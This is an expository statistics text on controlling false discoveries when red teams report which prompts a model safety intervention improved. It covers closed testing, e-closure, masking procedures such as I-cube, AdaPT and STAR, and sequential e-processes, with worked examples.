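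Splitting normally distributed data by fission also requires the variance, which analysts rarely know, as *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out. If a red team splits average harm scores from a judge and assumes too small a variance, the two parts are positively correlated. Prompts that look improved by chance in the first part then tend to look improved in the second, so some of the false improvements the split was meant to remove will pass.

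## Error bounds that hold for any choice of prompts

A red team that can't make fresh runs, or doesn't want to split its runs between choosing prompts and testing them, can use the same results for both. It then needs a bound on the false discoveries in every list it could have chosen, so that the bound holds for the list it does choose.

In most procedures, including BH, the user sets the error level and the procedure determines which hypotheses to report. Goeman and Solari proposed reversing these roles in 2011. In their procedure, the user picks any set of hypotheses, for any reason, and gets an upper bound on the number of false discoveries in it. The user can change the set after seeing the bound, as often as they like. The red-teamer who wanted to publish only the six listed prompts about biological weapons could do so, and would get a bound on the number of false discoveries among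 those six.

### Closed testing

The bounds come from closed testing, a method statisticians had long used to keep lists free of any false claim. It works in three steps.

1. Take every possible combination of prompts in the pool, including single prompts, and test the null that no prompt in the combination improved.
2. Keep a rejection only if the tests also rejected every larger combination that contains this one.
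3. Within the chosen set, find the largest combination whose null is still unrejected after step 2. The number of prompts in it is the bound.

The Simes test is a common choice for testing combinations in step 1. For a combination of $s$ prompts at the 5% level, it rejects if the smallest p-value is at most $0.05/s$, or the second smallest is at most $2 \times 0.05/s$, and so on, up to the largest being at most 0.05. These are BH's cutoffs, applied within the combination.

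Suppose the pool has four prompts with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, which makes 15 combinations. The Simes test rejects all but two of them, prompt 4 alone and prompts 3 and 4 together. For that pair, the cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.05, and both p-values exceed their cutoffs. The test rejects prompt 3 on its own because 0.03 is below 0.05, but Step 2 cancels that rejection because prompt 3 belongs to the unrejected pair. This leaves three unrejected combinations: prompt 3, prompt 4, and the two together.

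| Prompts chosen | Largest unrejected combination among them | False claims, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Prompt 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | Prompts 3 and 4 | 2 |
| All four | Prompts 3 and 4 | 2 |

BH at 5% would report the first three prompts as improved. Across the lists it produces, the average share of false discoveries is at most 5%. Closed testing gives a bound for this particular list: with 95% confidence, at most one of the three prompts is a false discovery.

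### Why one event is enough

Let $\mathcal{N}$ again be the set of prompts that did not improve. It is one of the combinations in step 1, and its null is true, so the Simes test rejects it with probability at most 5%. If the test does not reject $\mathcal{N}$, step 2 cancels the rejection of every smaller combination inside it, because each is part of a larger combination that the test did not reject.

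Now take any chosen set $R$. Its false discoveries are the prompts that belong to both $R$ and $\mathcal{N}$. They form a combination inside $\mathcal{N}$, so it is unrejected, and the largest unrejected combination in $R$ must be at least as big. Writing $t(R)$ for the bound, this gives

$$P\big(|\mathcal{N} \cap R| \le t(R)\ \text{for every } R\big) \ge 0.95.$$

The argument doesn't depend on why the team chose $R$. All the bounds are correct whenever the test gives the right result for one particular combination, so searching through them for an attractive set doesn't raise the chance of error above 5%. A team can also publish several extracts, each with its own bound, and be 95% confident that all the bounds hold simultaneously.

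The Simes test is valid if the p-values of the unchanged prompts are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence. For any other dependence, Goeman and Solari give a version that divides the cutoffs for a combination of $s$ prompts by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1s$, much like the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction.

### Knowing that a group contains an improvement

Closed testing can show that a group contains a real improvement without showing which member it is. Goeman and Solari give an example with three hypotheses in which the tests reject every combination except the second hypothesis alone and the third alone.

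| Hypotheses chosen | False claims, at most | Real discoveries, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |

The tests did not establish prompt 2 or prompt 3 as a discovery on its own, but they rejected the hypothesis that both nulls are true, so at least one of the two is a real discovery.

P-values can easily produce this pattern. Three prompts with p-values of 0.03 and a fourth with 0.50 would fit a case that Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2017) describe in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*. Each of the first three fails in combination with the fourth, as prompt 3 did above, so none is established as a real improvement on its own. But any two of the three contain at least one real improvement, and all three contain at least two.

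This helps someone who notices a theme only after seeing the results, as in a drug safety example from Goeman and Solari. They take 16 suspected side effects, none with a p-value below 0.02, and BH reports none of them. Three of the 16 concern the digestive system (diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting, and a sore mouth), with p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08. Closed testing with a test that adds the logarithms of the p-values gives 95% confidence that at least one of the three is real. This test requires independent p-values, and Goeman and Solari concede that independence is disputable for these data.

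A red team could use the same reasoning to claim that an intervention weakened at least one of three nerve-agent prompts. It would have to report this result for the group as a whole, because marking each prompt "improved" would claim much more than the evidence supports.

### Bounds for a pool of 200

A pool of 200 prompts has about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ combinations, and Goeman and Solari say that testing them all is practical only up to 20 to 30 hypotheses. Goeman and colleagues found a shortcut for the Simes test that gives the same bounds as testing every combination.

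The first step is to find $h$, the size of the largest unrejected combination in the whole pool. This takes at most one test per size, since it is enough to test the prompts with the largest p-values. In the pool of four, the test does not reject the two largest p-values together but does reject the three largest, so $h = 2$. The number of real improvements in a chosen set $R$ is then at least

$$d(R) = \max_{1 \le u \le |R|}\Big(1 - u + \big|\{i \in R : h\,p_i \le 0.05\,u\}\big|\Big).$$

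For each $u$, the formula counts the chosen prompts with p-values up to $0.05u/h$ and subtracts $u - 1$. For the first three prompts, the cutoff at $u = 1$ is 0.025. Two prompts meet it and nothing is subtracted, so the result is 2. At $u = 2$, all three meet the cutoff of 0.05, and subtracting 1 gives 2 again. At least two of the three are therefore real, so at most one is false, as before.

In the running example with 30 runs on each version, $h$ is typically about 179, so the team can be confident that at least 21 of the 200 prompts improved. The cutoff for $u = 1$ is 0.05/179, or 0.00028. About 16 prompts meet it, and the team can report any of them with 95% confidence that none is a false claim. For the list of 36 prompts that BH reported at 10%, the bound is much looser, at about 15 false claims, while the actual number was three.

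The bound can also show that an extract is weak. If the six entries about biological weapons all had p-values between 0.002 and 0.018, BH could have reported all six, but the formula gives $d(R) = 0$, so all six could be false. Themed extracts carry this risk, and a team that computed the bound would see it before publishing.

Goeman and colleagues also prove that reporting a prompt outside the BH list at the same level (here 5%) never increases the guaranteed number of improvements. A red-teamer may include such a prompt because its transcript is instructive, but doing so raises the bound on false claims by one.

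### Bounds along a ranked list

Many choices are simpler than picking an arbitrary set. A red team may rank its prompts by p-value and decide only where to stop. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, give a bound for every stopping point at once. If the list consists of the $k$ smallest p-values out of $n$, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the number of false discoveries is at most

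$$\left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\ln\big(1+\ln(1/\alpha)\big)}\,\big(1 + n\,p_{(k)}\big) \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The term $n\,p_{(k)}$ is roughly the number of p-values this small that luck would produce if no prompt had improved. Adding 1 and multiplying by the constant turns that estimate into a bound. At 95% confidence the constant is 2.16.

BH's 36th prompt had a p-value of 0.0152, so $n\,p_{(k)}$ is 3.04 and the bound is 2.16 × 4.04, which rounds down to 8. The next table compares the two methods on typical results for the running example.

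| Prompts with the smallest p-values | False claims at most, closed testing with Simes | False claims at most, Katsevich and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 3 |
| 36 | 15 | 8 |

The ranked-list bound is always at least 2 at this confidence level, because $n\,p_{(k)}$ is never negative. This makes it useless for a very short list, but it is clearly better for long ones. A team that wants the longest list with an FDP of at most 10%, at 95% confidence, would get about 30 prompts from this bound and about 22 from closed testing.

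A team that computes both bounds and reports the smaller one has made another choice after seeing the results. It can correct for this by computing each bound at 97.5% confidence, which raises the constant to 2.39 and the bound for the 36 prompts from 8 to 9.

Katsevich and Ramdas assume that the p-values of the unchanged prompts are independent. Their bound also covers extracts that skip entries, since an extract can't contain more false claims than the list it came from. But if the bound allows up to eight false claims in a list of 36, all six entries on biological weapons could be false, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the number of false claims in that extract. Closed testing usually works better for small themed extracts.

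### The e-Closure Principle

Closed testing gives a bound for each set at a stated confidence. Xu and colleagues developed a counterpart for the FDR, the e-Closure Principle, which produces a collection of lists. The user may choose any of them after seeing all the data.

It starts with one e-value $e_S$ for every combination $S$ of prompts, as evidence against the claim that no prompt in $S$ improved. A list $R$ is permitted at level $\alpha$ if

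$$e_S \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|} \quad\text{for every } S.$$

The second fraction is the FDP that the list would have if $S$ were exactly the set of unchanged prompts. The condition therefore covers every possible set of unchanged prompts, and the higher the list's FDP would be under a given set, the stronger the evidence against that set must be.

The proof is as short as the one for e-BH. One of the combinations is the true set $\mathcal{N}$, and for that one the condition says that the FDP of every permitted list is at most $\alpha e_{\mathcal{N}}$. Since $e_{\mathcal{N}}$ averages at most 1,

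$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{R\ \text{permitted}} \text{FDP}(R)\Big] \le \alpha.$$

Even a user who always picked the permitted list with the highest FDP would have an average FDP of at most $\alpha$. Xu and colleagues also prove that every procedure with a valid FDR guarantee is a special case of this construction.

If the team has an e-value for each prompt, it can use closed e-BH, which takes $e_S$ to be the average e-value over $S$. This average is valid however the e-values depend on each other. In an example from the paper, two prompts have e-values of 15 and 5, and the level is 10%. Ordinary e-BH reports neither prompt, because reporting one requires an e-value of at least 20 and reporting both requires at least 10 for each. Closed e-BH checks three possibilities.

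| Prompts that did not improve, if | Average e-value | Needed to report both | Needed to report only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the second | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The averages meet every requirement in both columns, so the team may report both prompts or only the first. It cannot report the second alone, because that would require an e-value of 10. The second prompt qualifies for the two-prompt list partly because of the evidence for the first.

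The gains on real data are substantial. With e-values for the monthly returns of 426 cryptocurrencies under a buy-and-hold strategy, e-BH made 3 discoveries at the 5% level and closed e-BH made 9. Closed BY, the improved Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, applies the principle to p-values. It raised the number of discoveries from 614 to 677 at the 5% level in a dataset of 4,919 hypotheses, and from 3 to 5 at the 10% level in the heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons. BH would have made 1,340 and 9 discoveries on these two datasets, so allowing for any dependence still reduces the number of discoveries by almost half.

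Closed e-BH gives a red team a simple rule for extracts. A set is always permitted if every e-value in it meets e-BH's threshold for a list of that length. With 200 prompts and α at 10%, the team may therefore publish any six prompts with e-values of at least 333. A smaller extract needs stronger evidence because one false entry is a larger share of it. (Some sets that fail this rule are still permitted, as the two-prompt example shows.)

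### Why BH leaves almost no choice

Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on BH and got almost no extra freedom. Their first construction gives each prompt on a BH list of length $r$ an e-value of $m/(\alpha r)$ and gives every other prompt zero. Unless BH reports the entire pool, this construction permits only the BH list itself and the empty list.

The running example shows why. Suppose that the six prompts extracted from the list of 36, along with the 164 unlisted prompts, are the ones that did not improve. The extract would then be entirely false, so the condition requires an e-value of $1/\alpha$, or 10. Each of the six has an e-value of 200/(0.1 × 36), or 55.6, and the other 164 have zero, so the average over the 170 is 1.96, which is too low. The construction gives every prompt that passed the cutoff the same e-value, whether its p-value was one in a million or barely low enough,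 so the extract can't benefit from strong evidence.

Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, gives a better construction, closed BH, which never reports fewer discoveries than BH and is also valid under independence or PRDS. When some p-values are much smaller than BH needs, closed BH makes it easier for prompts further down the ranking to pass. At the 10% level, it raised the number of discoveries from 12 to 15 in a dataset of 34 hypotheses and from 1,728 to 1,856 in the dataset of 4,919, but left the heart-attack trial at 9. The gain tends to be largest when many of the nulls are false, so a red team whose intervention fixed only a fifth of the prompts would probably gain little.

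Closed BH doesn't let red-teamers choose freely which prompts to report either. Apart from the empty list, the lists it permits all have the same length and differ by swapping entries with similar p-values. Goeman calls this freedom "essentially negligible". If closed BH returns a longer list than BH, the user can't go back to the BH list. A red team therefore has to decide between the two procedures before it sees the results, and publish the whole list either way.

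### Choosing the error level afterwards

With e-values, a team can also choose the level α after seeing the results, provided the e-values do not depend on α. Suppose the team with e-values of 15 and 5 had planned to use 5%. It cannot report any prompts at that level, but it can switch to 10% and report both. A team with very strong results could instead state a stricter level for the same list.

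The promise changes slightly when the level depends on the data. If $\tilde\alpha$ is the level that the team ends up stating, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FDP}(R)}{\tilde\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

This is the ordinary FDR guarantee when the level is fixed in advance. When the level is chosen afterwards, the guarantee allows the average FDP to exceed the average stated level. Suppose a developer states 5% in half of its evaluations and 20% in the other half. The guarantee would allow lists with no false claims in the first half and 40% false claims in the second. The average FDP would then be 20%, while the average stated level would be 12.5%.

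The guarantee still rules out the obvious abuse, in which a team runs BH at many levels and states the lowest one at which it reports something. For a single unchanged prompt, that level is the p-value, so the FDP is 1 and the ratio of FDP to level is $1/p$. The average of $1/p$ is infinite if the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1.

Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, measured the benefit of this flexibility by simulating a search for relevant variables with knockoffs, a method that compares each variable with an artificial copy. Only three variables were relevant, but at a level of 20% the standard version must report either at least five variables or none. It reported none in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. In those runs, the version with an adjustable level reported 3.27 variables on average, at an average level of 31%. In the other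 510 runs, it reported the same variables as the standard version and could lower the stated level to 18% on average.

A team can also switch to a stricter criterion afterwards. If the permitted collection includes lists with only one prompt, the team can collect all of those prompts into an inner list. A one-prompt list has an FDP of 0 or 1, so if any prompt on the inner list is a false discovery, the highest FDP among the permitted lists is 1. That highest FDP averages at most α, so the inner list contains a false discovery with probability at most α. At the 10% level, a report could include a short list that is entirely correct with 90% confidence and a longer one with an FDR of at most 10%.

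With closed testing, the team has to fix the 95% confidence level in advance, but the team and its readers can wait until they have seen the results to decide what share of false claims they will tolerate.

### What the freedom costs

| Procedure | What the team may choose afterwards | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| BH or closed BH | Almost nothing | FDP at most α on average |
| Closed e-BH | Any permitted list, and the level | FDP at most α on average, even for the worst permitted list (for a fixed level) |
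| Katsevich and Ramdas | Where to stop in the ranking | A 95% bound on the number of false claims |
| Closed testing with Simes | Any set | A 95% bound on the number of false claims |

The last two procedures give stronger guarantees than the first two because they cover more choices of prompts and apply to the report in hand instead of an average over reports. In return, red-teamers must report a shorter list or make a weaker claim about a long one. Katsevich and Ramdas compared both kinds of guarantee on genetic data, using a version of their bound for knockoffs with a larger constant of about 4.5. For height, requiring an FDR of at most 10% gave 3,284 discoveries, and requiring an FDP of at most 10% with 95% confidence gave 1,670. For diabetes, the numbers were 50 and zero. The stronger guarantee therefore removes the largest share of discoveries when there is little to find, which may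 well be the case for a modest safety intervention.

Choosing a set afterwards also gives a weaker guarantee than choosing the same set in advance. In Goeman and Solari's study of how ten body measurements relate to body mass, closed testing guaranteed that at least one of the four measurements picked by a standard selection method was relevant. If the researchers had named the same four before seeing the data, it would have guaranteed at least two. This is another reason to give themes known in advance their own pools and to keep the flexible bounds for themes discovered later.

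Closed testing is the safest choice for a published list that other people will quote in part. A developer could publish all the p-values so that readers can compute the bound for any extract. Closed e-BH suits the same cases as e-BH, if the team accepts a guarantee on the average proportion of false discoveries.

The bounds hold for any choice of prompts only if the team fixed the pool it chooses from in advance. Goeman and Solari require a finite set of hypotheses that the researcher can list beforehand. Dropping the prompts with the largest p-values from the pool would make the bounds too low, just as it breaks BH's guarantee.

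## Hiding part of the data from the person who chooses

Closed testing lets a red-teamer see every result before choosing, which makes its bounds loose. Masking shows the red-teamer only part of the data, which they may use in any way to select prompts. A colleague or a program holds back the rest and uses it to estimate the share of false discoveries. The team still has to fix the pool in advance, but it doesn't have to set any runs aside for testing.

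### The I-cube algorithm

*Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* (Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2021) introduces I-cube, a masking procedure for identifying which participants in a randomized trial benefited from the treatment. This is difficult because a coin flip assigns each participant to treatment or no treatment, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

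The analyst starts with everyone's outcome and characteristics, such as age and sex, but doesn't know who received the treatment. She predicts each person's outcome from the characteristics alone. Once a person's assignment is known, they get a positive sign if they were treated and did better than predicted, or were untreated and did worse. Otherwise, they get a negative sign.

1. Every participant starts as a candidate.
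2. A program that knows the assignments counts the signs among the candidates, tells the analyst both totals, and estimates the FDR as

$$\widehat{\text{FDR}} = \frac{\text{negative signs} + 1}{\max(\text{positive signs},\,1)}.$$

3. If the estimate is at or below the target, the procedure stops and reports the candidates with positive signs.
4. Otherwise, the analyst removes a candidate who she thinks did not benefit. The program reveals that person's assignment, and the procedure returns to step 2.

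The analyst can base each removal on a statistical model, medical knowledge or a hunch, and can change her approach as she sees more assignments. A bad approach makes the final list shorter but doesn't raise the FDR above the target.

### Why the choices do no harm

If the treatment did nothing for a participant, their outcome would have been the same either way, so it contains no information about the coin flip that assigned the treatment. Their sign is therefore no more likely to be positive than negative, whatever the analyst saw before deciding to keep them. Among the kept participants who did not benefit, there should be about as many negative signs as positive ones, so the analyst can use the number of negative signs to estimate the unknown number of false discoveries. Participants who benefited but have a negative sign only make the estimate more cautious.

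The analyst also stops as soon as the estimate looks good, which could bias it. The added 1 prevents this. Let $V^+$ and $V^-$ be the numbers of positive and negative signs among the remaining participants who did not benefit. With six positive and three negative signs, the ratio $V^+/(1+V^-)$ is 1.5. If the analyst removes one of these nine participants, she can't tell which sign she is removing. The ratio falls to 5/4 with probability 2/3 and rises to 6/3 with probability 1/3, so on average it stays at 1.5. The average ratio is at most 1 before anyone is removed, and removals never increase it, so it is at most 1 whenever she stops.

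At that moment $1+V^-$ is at most $\alpha$ times the number of people reported, which gives

$$\text{FDP} \le \alpha\,\frac{V^+}{1+V^-}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{FDR} \le \alpha.$$

### Cross-fitting, simulations and extensions

In the basic version, while all the assignments are hidden, the data fit equally well if the sign of every effect is reversed. The analyst may therefore mistake people who benefited for people who were worse off and remove them. To address this, Duan and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves and run the procedure on each, at half the target level. While working on one half, the analyst sees the complete data for the other. The two analyses must not exchange information, so one person can't do both.

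They tested this cross-fitted version on 500 simulated participants with a target FDR of 20%. The treatment helped about 15% of them a lot and slightly harmed 43%. For comparison, they fitted linear models, computed a p-value for each person and applied BH. The true effects were not linear, and the FDR of this method went well above 20%. The cross-fitted version stayed within the target and found a similar share of the people who benefited. Its guarantee relies on the coin flips, so it holds even if the model is wrong.

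In those results, a reported person is a false discovery only if the treatment had no effect on them. When Duan and colleagues also counted people whom the treatment had harmed, the FDR could exceed the target. They fixed this with an extension for "no benefit" nulls that also hides the candidates' outcomes, but it found slightly fewer of the people who benefited.

A further extension handles pairs of participants, one treated and one not. The analyst sees both outcomes but not which person was treated. The sign is positive if the treated person did better. Pairing helped most when the two people had identical characteristics.

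### Applying masking to prompts

Duan and colleagues don't discuss red-teaming, but the paired form of their method is easy to apply to it. In this application, which they didn't test, a prompt takes the place of a pair, since the team runs the same text on both versions. A colleague runs every prompt the same number of times on each version, has a judge label the outputs, and gives the red-teamer the two counts of harmful outputs in order of size. For a prompt with 10 harmful outputs before and 2 after, the red-teamer sees "10 and 2" but not which version produced which count. The sign is positive if the new version has the smaller count, and a tie counts as negative.

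In the running example with 20 runs on each version, suppose the red-teamer removes prompts in batches, starting with those that have the smallest gaps between the two counts. A typical evaluation might go like this.

| Prompts still in | Positive | Negative | Estimated FDR | False among the positives (unknown to her) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 110 | 90 | 83% | 70 |
| Gap of at least 5 | 49 | 12 | 27% | 12 |
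| Gap of at least 7 | 32 | 3 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Gap of at least 8 | 24 | 1 | 8% | 1 |

With a 10% target, she stops at the last row and reports 24 prompts.

She can also use what she knows about the prompts. Suppose again that 60 of the unchanged prompts are about biological weapons. After removing a few of these with large gaps, she sees that about half of the ones she removed got worse, concludes that the intervention did nothing for this theme, and removes the rest. On average, this raises the number of real improvements on her list from about 22 to about 26. This is valid because the directions of the remaining prompts were still hidden when she decided, whereas dropping a theme after seeing its p-values would break BH's guarantee.

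The method needs the two counts to be exchangeable, meaning that for an unchanged prompt, swapping the "before" and "after" labels would not change the probability of the data. The coin flip ensures this in a trial, but with prompts it depends on how the team runs the comparison. Both versions need the same number of runs, the same sampling settings and a judge with the same error rates on each, and the results for different prompts must be independent. The "before" runs must also be new, to avoid regression to the mean. If they are, it doesn't matter if the red-teamer remembers how well a prompt used to work, because for an unchanged prompt that memory is equally informative about both counts.

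Prompts that got worse also belong to the null of no improvement. With yes-or-no labels, they cause no problem. For a gap of $d$,

$$\frac{P(\text{positive sign})}{P(\text{negative sign})} = \left(\frac{h^{\text{before}}/(1-h^{\text{before}})}{h^{\text{after}}/(1-h^{\text{after}})}\right)^{d},$$

which is at most 1 if the harmful rate stayed the same or rose. Graded scores are less safe. Suppose a prompt's harm score was 1 or 2 with equal probability before the intervention and is 1 or 3 with equal probability after it. The prompt got worse, but whenever the red-teamer sees the scores 1 and 2, the 2 must come from the old version and the sign must be positive. If she keeps pairs like this one, her list fills with false discoveries. A team that wants to use graded scores would have to hide them too, as in the extension for "no benefit" nulls.

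### The shortest possible list

Because of the added 1, the estimate can't fall below 1 divided by the number of positive signs. A target of 10% therefore requires at least ten reported prompts, and a target of 5% at least twenty.

| Negative signs left | Positive signs needed for 10% | Positive signs needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |

If an intervention fixed only six prompts, this procedure would almost never report them, however strong the evidence. BH at 10% can report a single prompt out of 200 if its p-value is at most 0.0005. In a simulation by Duan and colleagues with 80 subgroups of participants, a version of the interactive procedure found more of the subgroups that benefited than BH did when 40 benefited, but fewer when 20 did.

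Cross-fitting makes this worse. To keep the overall false discovery rate at 10%, each half must run at 5%, which requires at least 20 positive signs in that half to yield any discoveries. In the running example, each half would contain only about 20 real improvements, so cross-fitting would usually yield none. A red team can probably do without cross-fitting, since it can reasonably expect most large changes after a safety intervention to be improvements.

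A red-teamer who cares only about biological weapons can remove every other prompt at the start, as long as at least ten positive signs remain. If she instead picks six entries from the finished list, the guarantee doesn't apply to them, because, as with BH, it covers only the list as a whole.

### AdaPT and STAR

I-cube builds on two earlier procedures that mask p-values instead of treatment assignments. Lei and Fithian (2016), in *AdaPT*, let the analyst set a threshold for reporting, which can be more lenient for some kinds of hypothesis than for others. The analyst sees p-values in the middle of the range but not the extreme ones. A p-value of 0.007, for example, appears as "0.007 or 0.993". The procedure estimates the FDR as

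$$\frac{1 + \#\{p_i \ge 1 - s_i\}}{\max(\#\{p_i \le s_i\},\,1)},$$

where $s_i$ is the threshold for hypothesis $i$. If the estimate is too high, the analyst lowers the thresholds, which reveals more p-values, and tries again.

This works if, for any p below 0.5, the p-value of an unchanged prompt is no more likely to be p than 1 − p (for example, no more likely to be 0.007 than 0.993). Lei and Fithian call p-values with this property mirror-conservative and prove that permutation tests produce them. Fisher's exact test is a permutation test, so AdaPT could use the p-values described earlier.

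The analyst loses little information to the masking. By the time AdaPT is close to stopping, most p-values are visible, and many of those still hidden are so extreme that the analyst can guess whether they are near 0 or near 1. Lei and Fithian tested this on the responses of 22,283 genes in breast cancer cells to a low dose of oestrogen. For false discovery rate targets below about 20%, estimates from the masked data correlated almost perfectly with estimates from the full data. AdaPT also made more discoveries than the twelve other methods they tried, including BH, when it could use each gene's response to higher doses. Most of this gain disappeared when they put the genes in random order. A red team can therefore expect little benefit if themes and wordings don't predict which prompts improved.

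Lei, Ramdas and Fithian (2017), in *STAR*, show the analyst the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ and hide which of the two it is. The main difference from AdaPT is that STAR reports every candidate that remains when it stops, including any with large p-values. The analyst therefore knows exactly what the list would contain and can give it a structure. A red team could require, for instance, that the list include either every wording of an attack or none. In the simplest version, the estimate is

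$$\frac{2 + 2\cdot\#\{p_i > 0.5\}}{1 + \text{number of candidates}},$$

so a 10% target needs at least 19 entries and a 5% target at least 39.

Both procedures assume that the p-values of the true nulls are independent. Lei and Fithian warn that when p-values are dependent, AdaPT can treat chance effects shared by neighbouring hypotheses as real.

### Recognising a version by its style

A red-teamer will want to read the outputs as well as the counts, but masking is most likely to fail when she does. If she can tell from an output's style which version produced it, she knows the hidden direction.

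Suppose that, in the running example, she can always tell which version is which. She removes the ties and then the prompts that got worse, until 10 negative and 110 positive signs are left. The estimated FDR is then 10%, so the procedure stops. But 70 of the 110 reported prompts are unchanged, so the FDP is 64%.

Imperfect recognition does less damage, and a lemma in Lei and Fithian's proof implies a limit. If the red-teamer can never be more than a probability $q$ sure that an unchanged prompt has a positive sign, and the signs remain independent, then

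$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With a 10% target, the limit is 15% if $q$ is 0.6, 30% if it is 0.75, and 90% if it is 0.9.

Recent work suggests that recognition is a realistic concern. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked language models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The detecting models cited cues such as hedged claims, dry wit and spaces around dashes. But they rarely named the exact version. The best did so for 10.7% of all texts, and for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

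That low figure is not very reassuring, because a red-teamer would have an easier task than the detectors did. They usually named an older model from the same developer, probably because they had seen little or no text from the new one. A red-teamer has only two versions to choose between, and every prompt she removes gives her another labelled example from each. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) found attribution hardest when both the subject matter and the model version differed from the training examples. Neither would differ for her.

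Two versions of one model are harder to tell apart than models from different developers. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), most errors came from pairs within a family, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. But *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites studies that found distinguishing signals even between models that differed only in their random starting values or training data order. A safety intervention may leave a much clearer trace, such as a new standard phrase for refusals. None of these studies tested whether people can tell a model's old version from its new one, so $q$ is unknown for real red-teamers.

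Rewriting the outputs to remove the style helps only partly. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of seven models wrote a passage, a task on which guessing would score about 14%. The classifier's accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a deliberate change of style.

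The safer remedy is to show the red-teamer scores instead of outputs, ideally just the two counts from yes-or-no labels. She can still use the prompt's text, theme and trick, and she can read a prompt's transcripts once she has removed it. The colleague who prepares the counts also has to strip out file names, timestamps and anything else that differs between the versions. This hides more than blind judging does, because a blind judge still sees the outputs.

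### Compared with fresh runs

With 20 runs per version for each of the 200 prompts, or about 8,000 outputs, a red-teamer who uses masking and removes the smallest gaps first would find about 22 of the 40 real improvements on average. The earlier figures for the same number of outputs were about 25 for BH on all the prompts and about 33 for a short first look followed by fresh runs. With 30 runs per version, the figures would be about 34 for masking and about 35 for BH.

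Masking works better when the data contain a pattern that the red-teamer can spot. Every prompt in the example started at a harmful rate of 0.5, so a smaller count of four or less is rare among unchanged prompts. If she noticed this and kept the prompts whose smaller counts were lowest, she would find nearly all 40 improved prompts with 20 runs per prompt. Real prompts start from different rates, so the pattern would be much less clear.

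Fresh runs are usually the better choice if both versions are still available. Red-teamers can then read every transcript from the first look and confirm a list of any length. Masking is more useful when nobody can generate more outputs. If a developer has retired the old version and kept 20 labelled runs per prompt, splitting them leaves ten for choosing and ten for testing, and BH on the second half would typically confirm fewer than ten of the 40 real improvements. Masking uses all 20 runs for both choosing and testing.

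However, the team gets only one attempt. Duan and colleagues point out that restarting such a test with a small change after examining all the data would be p-hacking. Once the red-teamer has seen the directions, trying a different way of choosing requires new outputs.

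## Testing while an automated search is still running

Masking, like BH and closed testing, requires the team to fix the pool of prompts in advance. An automated search has no such pool. For example, Zhang and colleagues' system first covers every category of risk, then divides its remaining rounds between categories it has barely tested and categories that have scored badly. The model that writes the attacks also receives excerpts from earlier answers, their scores and the judge's reasons.

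When a developer runs an automated search on both versions of a model to find prompts that improved, earlier results determine which prompt comes next, how many runs it gets and when sampling stops. The number of hypotheses is also random, because a search that succeeds early may use its budget to follow up that success instead of trying new prompts. The developer could wait for the search to finish and confirm the prompts it selected on fresh runs, but would then have to discard all the evidence from the search.

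### Stopping at will

Zhou and colleagues point out that constant checking makes a false rejection certain if testing goes on long enough. A tester who recomputes the p-value after every run and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will therefore eventually report an improvement in any unchanged prompt.

An e-process solves this problem. It is a running e-value $E_t$ whose average under the null is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results. The bet on pairs of runs described earlier, with factors of 1.5 and 0.5, gives an e-process. If the prompt did not improve, the next bet makes no money on average, whatever has happened so far. Stopping early only skips bets that are fair or worse, so no stopping rule can raise the average above 1.

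Ville's inequality follows from this:

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose α is 5% and the tester stops when the e-process first reaches 20. If the prompt has not improved, the e-process averages at most 1 at stopping, so it can reach 20 in at most one evaluation in twenty. The tester can therefore check after every pair and claim an improvement the first time the e-process reaches 20. For a prompt whose harmful rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1, this takes about 22 pairs on average.

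A sequence of e-values is an e-process only if it stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. Converting Fisher's p-value from all the runs so far gives a valid e-value for any number of runs fixed in advance, but not if the tester stops when the e-value looks best. The tester can instead compute a p-value for each new batch, convert it to an e-value and multiply the e-values together.

### Why one threshold per prompt is not enough

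Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false claim about one prompt. With α at 10%, the threshold is 10, and each prompt that did not improve has at most a 10% chance of reaching it. In the running example, 160 prompts did not improve, so up to 16 of them would reach the threshold on average. If all 40 improved prompts also reached it, the FDP would be about 29%.

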